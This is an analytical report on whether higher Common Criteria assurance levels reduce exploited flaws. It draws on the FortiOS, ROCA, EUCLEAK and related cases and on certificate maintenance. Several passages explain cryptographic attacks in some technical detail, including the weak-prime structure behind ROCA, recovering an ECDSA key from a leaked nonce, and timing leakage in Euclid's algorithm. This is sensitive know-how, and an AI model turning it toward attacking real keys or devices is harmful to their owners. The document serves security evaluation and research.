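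In January 2026, customers who had installed the patch reported new break-ins. Attackers had found a second flaw in the same feature. This flaw let someone with their own FortiCloud account log in to other customers' devices. Fortinet temporarily switched off the sign-on service for everyone, then restored it only for devices with fixed software. AhnLab's *Fortinet Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24858)* lists FortiOS 7.2 from release 7.2.0 onwards among the affected versions.

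The laboratory completed its evaluation on 17 February 2026, about three weeks after the second flaw became public. Brown reports that the evaluators searched for publicly known vulnerabilities by product name, identified several potential ones and judged that some were not exploitable or were covered by the instructions. They tested the rest and could not exploit any. Brown doesn't mention FortiCloud or say which fixes the certified build contained.

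Several explanations could reconcile this result with the attacks. The certified build may have included the patches, or the certified settings may have kept cloud sign-on off. Fortinet may also have considered the feature outside the TOE, as it did with other login services, although its list of exclusions doesn't include it. Even if the flaw was present, an attacker on the internet could not have reached the web interface in the evaluated configuration, because only trusted administrators have access to the management network. The private Evaluation Technical Report probably shows which explanation applies, but customers can't read it.

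Probably few of the victims were running the certified software, because FortiGate firewalls ship without it. A customer has to download the certified build, install it and switch on a special mode. Fortinet also doesn't present an EAL as a promise of security. An employee who posts as Jonathan_Body_FTNT wrote that an EAL "does not measure the security of the system itself" but only the level of testing.

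### How a database would count the case

The FortiCloud flaws also show that an automatic comparison could be misleading. The American scheme validated FortiOS 7.2 in October 2025, according to NIAP's *Validation Report FortiGate/FortiOS 7.2* (2025), before either flaw was public. The Dutch scheme certified version 7.2.8 at EAL4+ in February 2026, after both were public. The sec-certs correlations counted only vulnerabilities that became public while a certificate was valid. Under that rule, both flaws would count against the American certificate, which has no assurance level, and neither against the Dutch one, although both certificates cover the same product family.

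In practice, the EAL4+ certificate would also get a zero because its sec-certs record, *Fortinet FortiOS® 7.2, version 7.2.8*, shows no matching product in the vulnerability database and therefore no CVEs. Anyone who used these matches to link CISA's catalogue to the certificates would conclude that the product had no exploited flaws. The catalogue can't be used to correct this mistake, because its entries name a vendor and a product, often just "Multiple Products", but not the affected builds. Researchers would have to compare the vendor's announcement for each flaw with the Security Target.

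### When the flaw arrives later or lies underneath

Some exploited flaws enter a product after its evaluation. CCEVS's *Validation Report Juniper Networks Security Appliances* records that the laboratory SAIC finished evaluating the appliances in June 2012. In December 2015 Juniper announced it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen firewalls. Part of that code was a backdoor that let anyone who knew a hidden password log in as an administrator. This backdoor first appeared in releases from late 2013, so the 2012 evaluation could not have found it at any assurance level. A higher level might have helped indirectly, since Common Criteria also grades how vendors protect their premises and source code, but the public evidence doesn't show how the intruders got in.

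Attackers can compromise a certified product through the hypervisor beneath it, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer. Customers can run FortiOS as a virtual machine on VMware's ESXi, and Fortinet's Security Target places the hypervisor outside the TOE. In March 2025 VMware's owner, Broadcom, patched three ESXi flaws that attackers were already using. Together, the flaws could let someone with administrator rights inside one virtual machine break out and take over the whole computer. The attacker would then control any certified firewall on that computer, even if the firewall's own code had no flaws. VMware earned EAL4+ certificates for early versions of ESXi, but the 2025 patches were for much later releases, so these attacks are little evidence of whether that evaluation worked.

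### Why the cases can't show the effect of a level

The FortiOS cases show that attackers have exploited a product line with several EAL4+ certificates, but not that anyone exploited a certified build. Every product in the table was included because someone attacked ordinary copies of it, so the table can't show whether a higher level makes exploitation more or less likely. Apart from one certificate with no level, every certificate in the table is EAL4+ or higher, so there are no lower levels to compare.

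Adding other vendors would not solve this problem. Network Incidents lists at least 18 flaws in network equipment that CISA added to its catalogue between 1 October and 20 November 2026, including three in Ivanti's Connect Secure VPN gateway and one each in Cisco's ASA firewall, Palo Alto Networks' PAN-OS and Citrix's NetScaler. Attackers would target this equipment for the access it gives, whatever the products' assurance level.

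Patel notes that the American government requires certification for products in national security systems, so large vendors that want this business have to get it. Most exploited business firewalls will therefore come from vendors that certify, but this doesn't mean that certification makes firewalls easier to exploit.

How CISA selects flaws for its catalogue also makes the comparison harder. Government purchasing rules steer agencies towards certified products, and CISA lists flaws that matter to agencies. Suppose attackers exploit a certified firewall and an uncertified one equally often, but only the certified one is common in government. Its flaws are more likely to enter the catalogue, so certification will look harmful even though it made no difference.

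What is missing is the number of products that attackers did not exploit. Suppose a researcher finds twelve firewalls with exploited flaws, eight at EAL4+ and four at EAL2. The higher level seems to do worse. The researcher then counts every firewall certified at each level and follows them all for five years:

| Invented example | Exploited | Not exploited | Total | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
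| EAL4+ | 8 | 72 | 80 | 10% |
| EAL2 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 20% |

In this example, products at EAL4+ were half as likely as those at EAL2 to have an exploited flaw. If there had been 40 products at each level, the same twelve cases would have given the opposite result, 20% at EAL4+ and 10% at EAL2. A list of attacked products provides only the first column, which is consistent with both results.

Even the complete table would be weak evidence. If the assurance level had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in four. Researchers would need about 200 products at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10%, and they would still have to allow for differences in popularity and scope.

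There may not be many certified firewalls. The category shares in sec-certs imply about 290 certificates for firewalls and other boundary protection, many of them for successive versions of the same product. Network devices would add nearly 1,000, but a large share of those have no EAL.

Counting devices instead of products would provide more data and come closer to what a buyer wants to know. Fortinet's certified builds have their own build numbers, so investigators responding to a break-in could record whether the firewall was running a certified build and whether its settings matched the evaluated configuration. To calculate rates, researchers would also need to know how many customers run the certified build without being attacked. Fortinet could estimate this from its download records and the devices that contact its update servers.

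## Products certified at the highest levels: security chips and separation kernels

Security chips are a good test of whether high assurance prevents exploited flaws, because evaluators test most of them at AVA_VAN.5, against the strongest attacker on the scale. The chips are used in passports, bank cards, laptops and login tokens, and their main purpose is to store a secret key that nobody can extract, even with physical access to the device. Janovsky and colleagues left these chips out of their correlations, so the evidence again comes from individual cases. In the five best-known cases, researchers recovered secret keys from certified chips or close relatives of them.

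### ROCA and the Estonian identity card

RSA, a common method for signing and encrypting, starts with two large prime numbers, p and q. The device publishes their product, N, and keeps the primes secret. Anyone who can work out p and q from N can sign documents as the owner, but for a properly made 2,048-bit key this is far beyond any known computer.

Infineon, one of the three largest makers of secure chips, supplied a software library that generated RSA keys on its chips. Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017) that these keys were much weaker than they should have been. The flaw became known as ROCA.

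Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, and the library probably took a shortcut to save time. All its primes had the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is a fixed number, the product of at least the first few dozen primes, and "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. Only k and a differ from one prime to the next.

Suppose M were only 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. An ordinary prime above 7 can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65537 leave only 12 (1, 17, 47, 79 and so on), so an attacker can rule out the other 36 before starting. With the real M, the library drew the primes for a 512-bit key from about 2^99 numbers, when it should have drawn them from about 2^256.

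This structure made the keys easy to recognise. If p and q each leave one of the 12 remainders, their product does too, and anyone can check this because the product is public. With the real M, the check takes microseconds, and an unaffected 512-bit key has about a 1 in 2^154 chance of passing by accident.

It also made many keys possible to break. The cryptographer Don Coppersmith's method can recover a whole prime from about half the information in it. The attacker guesses a, calculates the remainder and uses Coppersmith's method to look for k. The library's own M leaves too many values of a to try, so the team replaced it with a smaller number that divides M. In the small version, dropping the 7 leaves 30, which reduces the number of remainders to try from 12 to 4. Each guess then gives less information about the prime, but in the real attack it is still enough for Coppersmith's method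 to work.

| Key length | Time on one processor core (worst case) | Cost on rented computers (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 bits | about 10^25 years | Out of reach |
| 4,096 bits | 1.3 billion years | Out of reach |

On average, the attack takes half the computation of the worst case. Attackers can split the work, so a thousand rented two-core machines would need at most 17 days for a 2,048-bit key. The team factored real 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys but extrapolated the 2,048-bit figure, which they checked on 24 unusually easy keys picked from 137,000.

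Estonia used 2,048-bit keys on its identity cards, which citizens use to sign contracts, deal with the state and vote online. Nemec and colleagues looked up the keys of 130,152 randomly chosen citizens and found that 55% were vulnerable. The keys of all 4,414 e-residents in their sample were also vulnerable.

The researchers had told Infineon about the flaw in early February 2017. Estonia's authorities learned of it on 30 August, shortly before local elections, according to the official statement in Schneier's *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card* (2017). The flaw affected almost 750,000 cards. An official called the risk theoretical and said there was no evidence that anyone had misused a digital identity, though Schneier guessed that things were worse than the politicians admitted. Former president Toomas Hendrik Ilves complained in IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president* that neither Infineon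 nor the card manufacturer, Gemalto, had warned the country.

Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* estimates that replacing the cards would have taken at least a year, partly because the new card would have needed its own certification. Estonia instead wrote software to update the existing cards remotely. In October, RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* announced that updates would start in November and that the police saw no reason to suspend the cards' digital certificates. But the government suspended the certificates in early November. Spanish police also deactivated the certificates on national identity cards produced since April 2015.

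### How one library reached so many certificates

Card makers usually buy a certified chip, often with the manufacturer's cryptographic library, and add an operating system and applications. The laboratory that evaluates the finished card reuses the results of the chip's evaluation and mainly checks that the card maker has followed the instructions for using the chip. This composite evaluation avoids a lot of repeated work, but any flaw that the chip's evaluators missed passes into every product built on the chip.

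*Chain of trust* estimates that an average smart card relies on nearly two other certified products. An Infineon chip certified in 2012 with the ROCA library had 77 other certified products relying on it directly or indirectly, more than any other component. In November 2023, 23% of all smart cards with valid certificates relied on at least one of the ten most relied-upon components. The researchers also examined 15 clusters of related products and judged that a critical flaw in the central component could spread to about 70% of its cluster. *Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) again finds that at least 10% of all certified products rely on about a dozen components.

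These links can help a government trace a flaw, but Estonia's case shows their limits. In June 2017 an Austrian health-service provider sent EU member states a warning that named two vulnerable card products. Janovsky and colleagues traced those products' certificates to two Infineon chips, and from there to more than a hundred other certificates. Estonia's card is not among them, because it used a different chip with the same library. To find it, an official would have had to know that the fault was in the library, but the warning mentioned the library only vaguely and did not name Infineon.

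Inherited flaws also complicate any count. ROCA was one mistake by one company, but the sec-certs program linked it directly to 16 certificates and found 119 more that refer to those 16. A researcher could count it as one flaw, 16 or 135, and that choice could greatly change the apparent record of the high levels.

### Four attacks on signing keys

The other four cases concern ECDSA, a newer signature method based on elliptic curves. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number k. It then combines k with its long-term secret key d and a number h calculated from the message:

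s = (h + r × d) / k (mod n)

The chip publishes r and s as the signature, where r depends on k, and n is a fixed public number. Whoever learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula and calculate the long-term key:

d = (k × s − h) / r (mod n)

Suppose n = 23, d = 7, k = 5, r = 4 and h = 3. The chip publishes s = 20. An attacker who knows k calculates 5 × 20 − 3 = 97, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 23. The attacker then needs to divide by r = 4, which here means multiplying by 6, because 4 × 6 = 24 leaves a remainder of 1. This gives 5 × 6 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 7, the secret key d.

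Cryptographers have known since 2001 that an attacker needs only a few bits of k from each of many signatures. In all four attacks, this information came from the time the chip took or from the electromagnetic signal it gave off.

- **TPM-FAIL** timed the signatures of Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), which protect keys in computers. One was a certified chip from STMicroelectronics.
- **Minerva** timed the signatures of the Athena IDProtect smart card.
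- **The Titan attack** measured the signal from the NXP chip in a Google login key.
- **EUCLEAK** measured the signal from the Infineon chip in the YubiKey 5, another login key.

| Flaw | Level | AVA_VAN | Time undetected | Equipment | Access needed | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | EAL5+ | 5 (4 for TPMs) | At least 5 years | Rented computers, up to $40,305 per 2,048-bit key | Public key only | No evidence in Estonia as of September 2017 |
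| TPM-FAIL (2019) | EAL4+ | Probably 4 or 5 | About 1 year after certification | Ordinary computer | Software on the victim's machine | None widely reported |
| Minerva (2019) | Probably EAL4+ | Probably 5 | About 7 years in the card, 10 in its library | Card reader and computer | Use of the card for thousands of signatures | None widely reported |
| Titan (2021) | EAL5+ for related chips | 5 | About 10 years | Electromagnetic probe and oscilloscope, about €10,000 | Device in hand for about 10 hours | None widely reported |
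| EUCLEAK (2024) | Up to EAL6+ | 5 (4 for TPMs) | 14 years | As for Titan | Opened device in hand for a few minutes | None widely reported |

"Probably" marks grades inferred from what buyers usually require of such products.

The EUCLEAK vulnerability is the most troubling case for the highest levels. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) counts about 80 evaluations of the affected chips at AVA_VAN.4 or 5 between 2010 and 2024, plus nearly 30 certificate updates, and none of these evaluations or updates led to a fix.

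The weakness was in the division by k. Infineon's library used a version of Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders. For k = 5 and n = 23, the steps are 23 = 4 × 5 + 3, 5 = 1 × 3 + 2, 3 = 1 × 2 + 1, and 2 = 2 × 1. The quotients 4, 1, 1 and 2 are enough to work back to 5. On the chip, the time each step took gave clues about its quotient, and a small probe held over the chip could pick up the differences in timing. Infineon tried to hide k by first multiplying it by a random number, but that number was only 32 bits long, so an attacker could search for it.

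Roche, who works at the French security company NinjaLab, first practised on a smart card that had a similar chip and let him choose the keys. Infineon had left the hiding step out of the card's signature checking, which involves no secrets, so he could study the algorithm directly. The project took two years, with long breaks. He recovered keys from the practice card and a YubiKey, and found strong signs of the same weakness in two newer Infineon products. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that every chip with its library was vulnerable, but it developed a fix that makes the random number as long as k.

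*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a request to reproduce EUCLEAK led the security company NCC Group to start working on electromagnetic side-channel attacks in late 2024.

One Infineon chip, the M7892 B11, had the ROCA library and was later found vulnerable to EUCLEAK. It received another certificate in 2020, at EAL6+, three years after ROCA had given reason to examine Infineon's cryptography more closely. Estonia's card update replaced the weak RSA keys with elliptic-curve keys on chips of the same family. Roche didn't test identity cards, so it is unclear whether the new keys were open to EUCLEAK. An attacker would in any case have needed the card itself.

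### Why the evaluators missed them

An evaluator who compared the ROCA library with its specification might have found nothing wrong, because the library produced two primes and a key of the right length. The flaw was in the method for choosing the primes, and Common Criteria evaluators don't judge the strength of cryptographic algorithms. Joye and Paillier published a similar method that picks a random value where Infineon always used 65537, and Nemec and colleagues found that it doesn't have the flaw.

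They also report that Infineon provided the library for certification without its source code. This seems to conflict with the rules, which require source code from EAL4 up, and with Roche, who writes that laboratories see the source code of Infineon's library. Perhaps Infineon gave the source code to the laboratory that evaluated the chip but not to the card makers and their laboratories.

Nemec and colleagues, however, found the flaw without the source code, by studying large numbers of keys that the chips had generated. A laboratory could have done the same. In 2013, cryptographers had already broken 184 keys from Taiwan's certified citizen cards, 81 of them with a method from the same family as Nemec's.

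Minerva probably arose from the way the card used its chip, and the two were evaluated separately. The chip's library offered both secure and fast functions, and its Security Target stated that the fast ones had no protection against this kind of measurement. The card's programmers seem to have called a fast function by mistake. The laboratory that evaluated the chip may have made no mistake, because the card's laboratory was responsible for checking that the card used the chip as instructed.

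Missing the TPM-FAIL flaw is harder to excuse than missing the Titan one. The mathematics behind TPM-FAIL was almost twenty years old, and the measurement needed only a clock. The Titan attack was much harder to find because the researchers had to measure a faint signal and first practise on similar cards. The public documents don't explain why the laboratory missed TPM-FAIL.

The evaluators had no published attack to follow for EUCLEAK. Roche found no earlier work on measuring this version of Euclid's algorithm, and a 2020 research paper described it as considered safe. However, the division visibly took different amounts of time for different signatures. This surprised Roche in such a sensitive operation, and evaluators could have followed it up.

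The 80 evaluations also amounted to far fewer than 80 independent searches, because many covered new versions of the same chip and laboratories can reuse earlier results for parts that haven't changed. Once the first evaluators had accepted the division, later ones had less reason to examine it again.

Even an evaluator who suspected some of these flaws might have allowed them to remain, because a flaw that takes a long time to find is rated as harder to exploit. On the general points scale, an attack that takes an expert more than six months scores 25, which is beyond what AVA_VAN.5 covers. EUCLEAK could have scored differently on the smart-card version of the scale.

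Nemec and colleagues also criticize giving products points for a secret design. They argue that secrecy delays the discovery of flaws, so that many more vulnerable devices are in use by the time someone finds one. ROCA fits this argument well, since cryptographers might have noticed the odd formula in an open design before Infineon had shipped tens of millions of chips.

### Serious flaws but few recorded attacks

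To use EUCLEAK against a YubiKey, an attacker has to steal it, open the case, measure the chip, close the case convincingly and return it before the owner notices. They usually need the owner's password too, and must repeat the measurement for every account. The cheaper version of the equipment costs about €10,000, but the oscilloscope Roche used for the YubiKey added about €30,000. He advises people to keep using affected keys because they still protect against fake login pages, a far more common threat. By contrast, attackers could exploit the FortiOS flaws remotely, against firewalls all over the world.

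GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) describes an attack that needs physical access and expensive equipment, and heise's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports a CVSS base score of 4.9, or medium, which reflects this difficulty. That score is reasonable for an office deciding what to patch first, but less reasonable as a measure of whether the evaluation worked, because buyers pay for such a chip so that a thief can't get the key out. If the sec-certs correlations had included chips, the medium score would have made the high levels look good on severity even though the chip had failed at its main purpose.

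ROCA is an exception because the attacker doesn't need physical access to the card. The main barrier was cost. Breaking one key on each of Estonia's 750,000 affected cards would have cost about $15 billion on average, but breaking the key of a single minister or company director would have cost about $20,000, which a criminal group or foreign government could easily afford. The attacker also needed the victim's public key, and Estonia restricted access to its public directory of keys as soon as it learned of the flaw.

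The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence of security for chips than it would be for firewalls. A break-in at a firewall often leaves altered settings, new accounts or strange traffic. Someone who has calculated a chip's secret key can sign a document on another device, and the signature looks the same as a real one. The lack of evidence of misuse in Estonia is encouraging, but it can't rule out a few careful forgeries. Such attacks could also be missing from CISA's catalogue.

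Even so, mass exploitation would probably have come to light, and none seems to have happened. This gives the exploitation hypothesis some support. It also fits the intent of AVA_VAN.5, under which evaluators are meant to reject chips that can be broken with little effort, so the remaining flaws should mostly be hard to exploit.

A comparison with an uncertified device suggests that certification, or the kind of design it demands, makes attacks harder. In January 2020 Kraken Security Labs reported that it could extract the secret from a Trezor cryptocurrency wallet, which used an ordinary microcontroller instead of a certified security chip, with 15 minutes of access and a few hundred dollars of equipment. The Titan attack took ten hours and €10,000, although the two devices do similar jobs. But this is only one pair of products, and a good manufacturer could build protected chips without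 having them certified.

The other explanation is that chips are unattractive targets at any assurance level, because a criminal who wants to get into someone's account can send a link to a fake login page for almost nothing. A fair test would compare chips certified at different levels in the same kind of product and record how much time and money each successful attack took.

### Separation kernels, data diodes and formal proof

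Most products at EAL6 are security chips, but a few are small software systems. The best known is INTEGRITY-178B, which Green Hills Software makes for aircraft and military equipment. It is a separation kernel, a small operating system core that divides one computer into compartments and lets them exchange data only through approved channels. For example, a pilot's display and a secret radio can run on the same processor without exchanging information. The American scheme certified INTEGRITY-178B at EAL6+ in 2008, on one processor and circuit board.

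At EAL7, the typical product is a data diode such as the Fort Fox. It has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other, so data can cross in only one direction. Evaluators have to check a very narrow claim. The computers that prepare and receive the data run ordinary software and are outside the TOE. Malicious files can still cross in the permitted direction because the diode doesn't examine the data.

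At these levels, Common Criteria requires formal methods: describing the system in mathematical language and proving statements about it. At EAL6, the vendor writes a formal model of the security policy and proves that the permitted operations can never lead to a forbidden state. For a separation kernel, a forbidden state might be one in which compartment A has read data from compartment B without an approved channel. At EAL7, the vendor also describes the interfaces and the high-level design formally and proves that the two match. The proofs don't cover the step from the design to the program, which evaluators check by reading and testing.

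Beckert, Bruns and Grebing criticised this gap in their 2010 paper *Mind the gap*. They added that laboratories and vendors largely ignored the possibility of proving the program itself correct, although methods for doing so had improved greatly.

A proof about a model of a kernel applies to the program only if the program matches the model. Suppose the model has eight compartments, numbered 0 to 7, and the vendor proves that none can write into another's memory. If the program mistakenly checks that a compartment number is "no greater than 8" instead of "less than 8", a request for compartment 8 will pass the check and write into whatever lies next in memory, even though the proof about the model is still valid.

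Engineers at Rockwell Collins narrowed this gap for INTEGRITY-178B but did not close it. They wrote a detailed model that closely followed the C program, used a computer to prove the separation property for the model, and had reviewers compare the model with the program. This should catch many mistakes like the one above, as long as the reviewers don't overlook the same detail as the programmer.

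For small systems, it is possible to prove the code itself correct. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof for seL4, a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, after about 20 person-years of work. Requiring such a proof would have ruled out almost every other product at the time, which may be why the standard requires proof only of the design. The effort involved is a weaker objection now that AI agents can write long computer-checked proofs in days or weeks.

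But proving programs correct wouldn't have prevented most of the chip flaws, because a proof covers only the properties that someone has written down. The ROCA library did always produce two primes of the right size, so a proof of that property would have succeeded without revealing the flaw. In EUCLEAK, the division gave the right answers but leaked the secret through the time it took, which such proofs normally leave out. Some of the affected Infineon chips were certified at EAL6+, which includes a formal model of the security policy, but the model didn't reveal the leak. Beckert and colleagues are right about the gap between the design and the program, but the gap between the design and the physical chip seems to have mattered more in practice.

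The recorded flaws closest to INTEGRITY-178B are in related systems. In 2019 the CVE list gained five entries, including buffer overflows, for a remote-login server on INTEGRITY 5.0.4, a general-purpose version of the system. The server was an add-on, and the entries don't concern the separation kernel that the American scheme evaluated. A buyer could easily have missed this difference if a brochure mentioned both INTEGRITY and EAL6+.

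### Level, code size and outside scrutiny

A small system may have no known exploited vulnerabilities for at least three reasons: the work required for a high assurance level prevented or removed flaws, the system has little code that could contain them, or few people have looked for them. These reasons are hard to separate.

Suppose programmers leave one security flaw in every 10,000 lines of code. A large operating system with 60 million lines would contain 6,000 flaws, and a kernel of 10,000 lines would contain one. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding and publishing each flaw, the operating system will have about 600 CVEs. The kernel has about a 90% chance of having none, even if its evaluation did nothing to improve its security.

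| Invented example | Chance of no CVEs in one kernel | Chance of no CVEs in 30 kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation removes no flaws | 90% | 5% |
| Evaluation removes 90% of flaws | 99% | 74% |

A clean record for one separation kernel is almost no evidence that the evaluation made it more secure, because a clean record is likely whether or not it did. Thirty kernels with clean records would be good evidence, but there have never been that many at EAL6 or above. Even more would be needed if outsiders look less hard for vulnerabilities in these kernels. A hobbyist can buy a YubiKey cheaply, while a kernel for military aircraft is difficult to obtain, let alone test.

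The chip cases suggest that the number of known flaws depends heavily on how closely researchers examine the chips. Two small groups found four of the five flaws. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found ROCA and Minerva, and NinjaLab found the Titan flaw and EUCLEAK. If these groups had worked on something else, far fewer flaws in products certified at the highest levels would be publicly known, but the chips would be just as weak. More groups might have found more flaws.

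Code size is also only a partial explanation. Small programs are easier to check, but that helps only if someone checks for the right kind of flaw. The cryptographic library on a security chip is tiny compared with an operating system, yet one short calculation in it remained vulnerable for 14 years.

The effect of the assurance level is easiest to see where the same design was evaluated at more than one level. Roche's evidence suggests that Infineon's TPMs, evaluated at AVA_VAN.4, shared the weak division with its smart-card chips, evaluated at AVA_VAN.5. The practice card was certified at EAL5+ and the YubiKey's chip at EAL6+. None of these evaluations exposed the flaw, even at the higher levels. The Fort Fox diode was certified at both EAL4+ and EAL7+, apparently on the same hardware, so the two certificates can differ only in what the evaluators knew about the device.

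Researchers could measure the effect more directly by giving each chip the same scrutiny. Equally skilled teams would get the same budget and time to attack chips certified at AVA_VAN.3, 4 and 5, all intended for similar products, and researchers would compare what each team extracted. Laboratories already have the skills and equipment, but persuading manufacturers to let them publish the results would be harder.

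## What happens to assurance after the certificate is issued

The flaws in Infineon's chips were already there during evaluation. Assurance can also weaken after certification, because vendors change their products and attackers get better, while the certificate still lists the same version number and AVA_VAN grade.

### The patch dilemma

Suppose the vendor of the Tarn 40, the invented firewall, learns about the malformed packet a year after certification and releases version 3.2.1 to fix the flaw. The ministry can install the patch and run a version that no laboratory has examined, or it can keep the certified version 3.2, which has a flaw that attackers know about. Patel points out that every operator of a certified product faces this choice whenever the vendor releases a security patch.

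For security alone, version 3.2.1 is the better choice because it is almost identical to the certified version and has one fewer known vulnerability. The choice is hard only for a ministry whose own rules require the certified version. Vendors face a similar choice, and Kaluvuri and colleagues think it obvious that vendors will fix the flaw and risk losing the certificate.

An evaluation's benefit shrinks over years of updates, though a single patch makes little difference. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an EAL4 evaluation removes 40% of the flaws in the code it covers and an EAL2 evaluation removes 10%. Each year the vendor replaces 15% of the code with new code that no evaluator sees. After four years, 52% of the evaluated code is left (0.85⁴). The EAL4 evaluation then accounts for a reduction of about 21% and the EAL2 evaluation for about 5%, so the gap has shrunk from 30 percentage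 points to 16. The loss would be smaller if the vendor's programmers applied habits learned from the evaluation to new code.

Settings change too. An administrator might forget to switch off a troubleshooting option and get no warning that the device has left its evaluated configuration. Patel suggests giving devices a command that reports whether they are still in that configuration, and notes that some vendors already supply tools for this.

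### How assurance continuity works

CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the Common Criteria Development Board, sets out the steps for extending a certificate to a changed product:

1. The vendor lists every change since the certified version and works out which of its design documents, manuals and tests the changes affect.
2. The vendor tests the new version and describes the effects in an Impact Analysis Report.
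3. The certification body reads the report and decides whether the changes are minor or major. It goes by their effect on assurance, so a change to a few lines of code can be major.
4. If the changes are minor, the certification body adds the new version to the existing certificate's listing and publishes a short Maintenance Report. A laboratory gets involved only if the vendor has also changed how it develops or delivers the product.
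5. If the changes are major, a laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing any earlier results that still apply, and the product gets a new certificate.

A bug fix can be a minor or a major change, and several minor changes can add up to a major one. CCDB lists a source code change to a product certified at EAL1 as an example of a minor change. Vendors don't have to submit source code at that level, so the change doesn't affect the evidence. At EAL4 the evaluators use the source code, so the same patch changes part of the evidence. It may still be a minor change, but vendors at higher levels have more evidence to recheck and probably need re-evaluation more often, which may make their products harder to keep certified.

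Maintenance is also not meant to give assurance against vulnerabilities or attack methods discovered since the original certificate, according to CCDB. It only establishes that the vendor's changes did no harm. For example, the certification body could accept a new version of the Tarn 40 with a corrected manual even if someone had just published an attack on the firewall's encrypted tunnel.

Attackers are much faster than this process. In the FortiCloud case, they were logging in to firewalls within days of Fortinet's announcement. A vendor in Japan would have to spend those days writing an Impact Analysis Report and sending it for a preliminary review before it could apply. IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity* page tells vendors to apply at least three months before the certificate expires but gives no time limit for the agency's own decision. Re-evaluation is likely to take longer. Kaluvuri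 and colleagues say a full evaluation at a level such as EAL4 takes one to two years, by which time the vendor has often released a newer version. Patel also writes that maintenance is slower than patching, but gives no figures for either. Among the 25 updates that the sec-certs team read, one fixed three public flaws three years after certification, which may be the slowest known case.

The rules have since become more flexible. In 2021, vendors could generally use maintenance for two years after certification. They can now apply until the certificate expires, according to CCDB's *保証継続* (2024), the Japanese translation of the current edition. This makes it easier to keep a patched version on the list, but a listed version may now come almost five years after the last one a laboratory tested. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), a certification can also cover patches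 that the vendor applies through a process assessed in advance.

### Do maintained products have fewer known flaws?

Most vendors certified a product once and did not use maintenance afterwards. In a 2014 study, Kaluvuri and colleagues analysed 1,532 certified products and 344 maintained versions, and reported that 22% of products were under maintenance, or about 15% excluding chips and smart cards. (The 22% seems to be 344 divided by 1,532. As a share of all 1,876 entries, it would be 18%.)

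The team then searched the US National Vulnerability Database by hand for operating systems and databases certified at EAL4+. The table shows how many had at least one published vulnerability.

| Products at EAL4+ | Under maintenance | Not under maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 25% | 85% |
| Operating systems | 22% | Not reported |

The difference between the databases is striking, but it can't show that maintenance made them safer, for several reasons.

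The samples were probably very small. Kaluvuri and colleagues don't give the number of products behind these percentages, but a chart in their paper shows only 13 databases certified at EAL4 or EAL4+ under version 3.1 of the standard. One flawed product out of 4 would give 25%, and 11 out of 13 would give 85%. With samples that small, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty.

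Maintained products also differ from the rest. Vendors can use maintenance only for small changes, so it suits stable products, which may have fewer flaws anyway. A maintained version is newer than the one originally certified, so researchers have had less time to find its flaws, and it may include patches for flaws counted against the older version. A few widely used products could also account for much of the 85%, since several databases in the chart are editions of Oracle's.

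The maintenance procedure itself is unlikely to have such a large effect, because nobody searches the product for new vulnerabilities. The patches in a vendor's update could well have one, but customers would get the same benefit from installing them if the vendor skipped the procedure. Kaluvuri and colleagues don't claim that any of the flaws were in the evaluated configuration. They use the figures to argue that certification needs a better way of dealing with new vulnerabilities.

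Every product in the comparison was at EAL4+, so the figures can't show the effect of a higher level either.

### Testing an old product against new attacks

A product that never changes can still become easier to attack, for example when someone publishes a quicker method or the equipment becomes cheaper.

In a report on an Infineon chip certified at EAL6+, Germany's information security agency (BSI, 2025) warns that attack methods evolve and that the chip's resistance to new ones needs to be reassessed. It recommends doing this regularly, for example every year, if other companies rely on the results to certify their own products. The certificate is valid for five years, until July 2030.

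In a reassessment, the laboratory tests the same version of the product against current attacks. It usually repeats only the vulnerability analysis. The evaluators start from the list of potential vulnerabilities they made the first time and score the attacks again. They can test residual vulnerabilities that were once too hard to exploit, and they search for new ones. The product passes if it still meets its original AVA_VAN grade. What happens next depends on whether the company that requested the work, usually the vendor, lets the certification body publish the report:

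| Result | Report published | Report not published |
|---|---|---|
| Original grade confirmed | Certificate extended, typically by five years from the reassessment | Expiry date stays the same |
| Original grade not confirmed | Expiry date stays the same, and the grade the product reached becomes public | Certificate moves to the archive |

A chip that fails can therefore keep its certificate until the original expiry date, as long as the vendor admits the lower grade. In Japan, a vendor that declines publication when it applies can't change its mind later. *Surveillance des produits certifiés* (2020), the procedure of the French agency ANSSI, gives the vendor a month after it learns the result to decide, and ANSSI does not publish if the vendor doesn't reply.

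One weakness of reassessment is that it is mostly voluntary and the vendor pays for it. ANSSI can request it for a product with a current certificate, but the vendor can end regular monitoring with an e-mail. A second weakness is that the laboratory that did the original evaluation normally does the reassessment too and reuses its earlier results. This practice probably helped the EUCLEAK flaw go unnoticed. A different laboratory would cost more but would be more likely to question the first one's assumptions.

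A chip can also pass because its instructions have changed. If a new attack works only when card makers use the chip in a certain way, the manufacturer can add a warning to the manual. ANSSI requires the laboratory to rate the chip under both the old and the new instructions. The rating under the old instructions matters because cards already in use were programmed under them. Eurosmart, the chip industry's association, accepts in *Managing the risk for chip-based documents* (2022) that such cards may be at risk, and calls the gradual loss of protection "security erosion".

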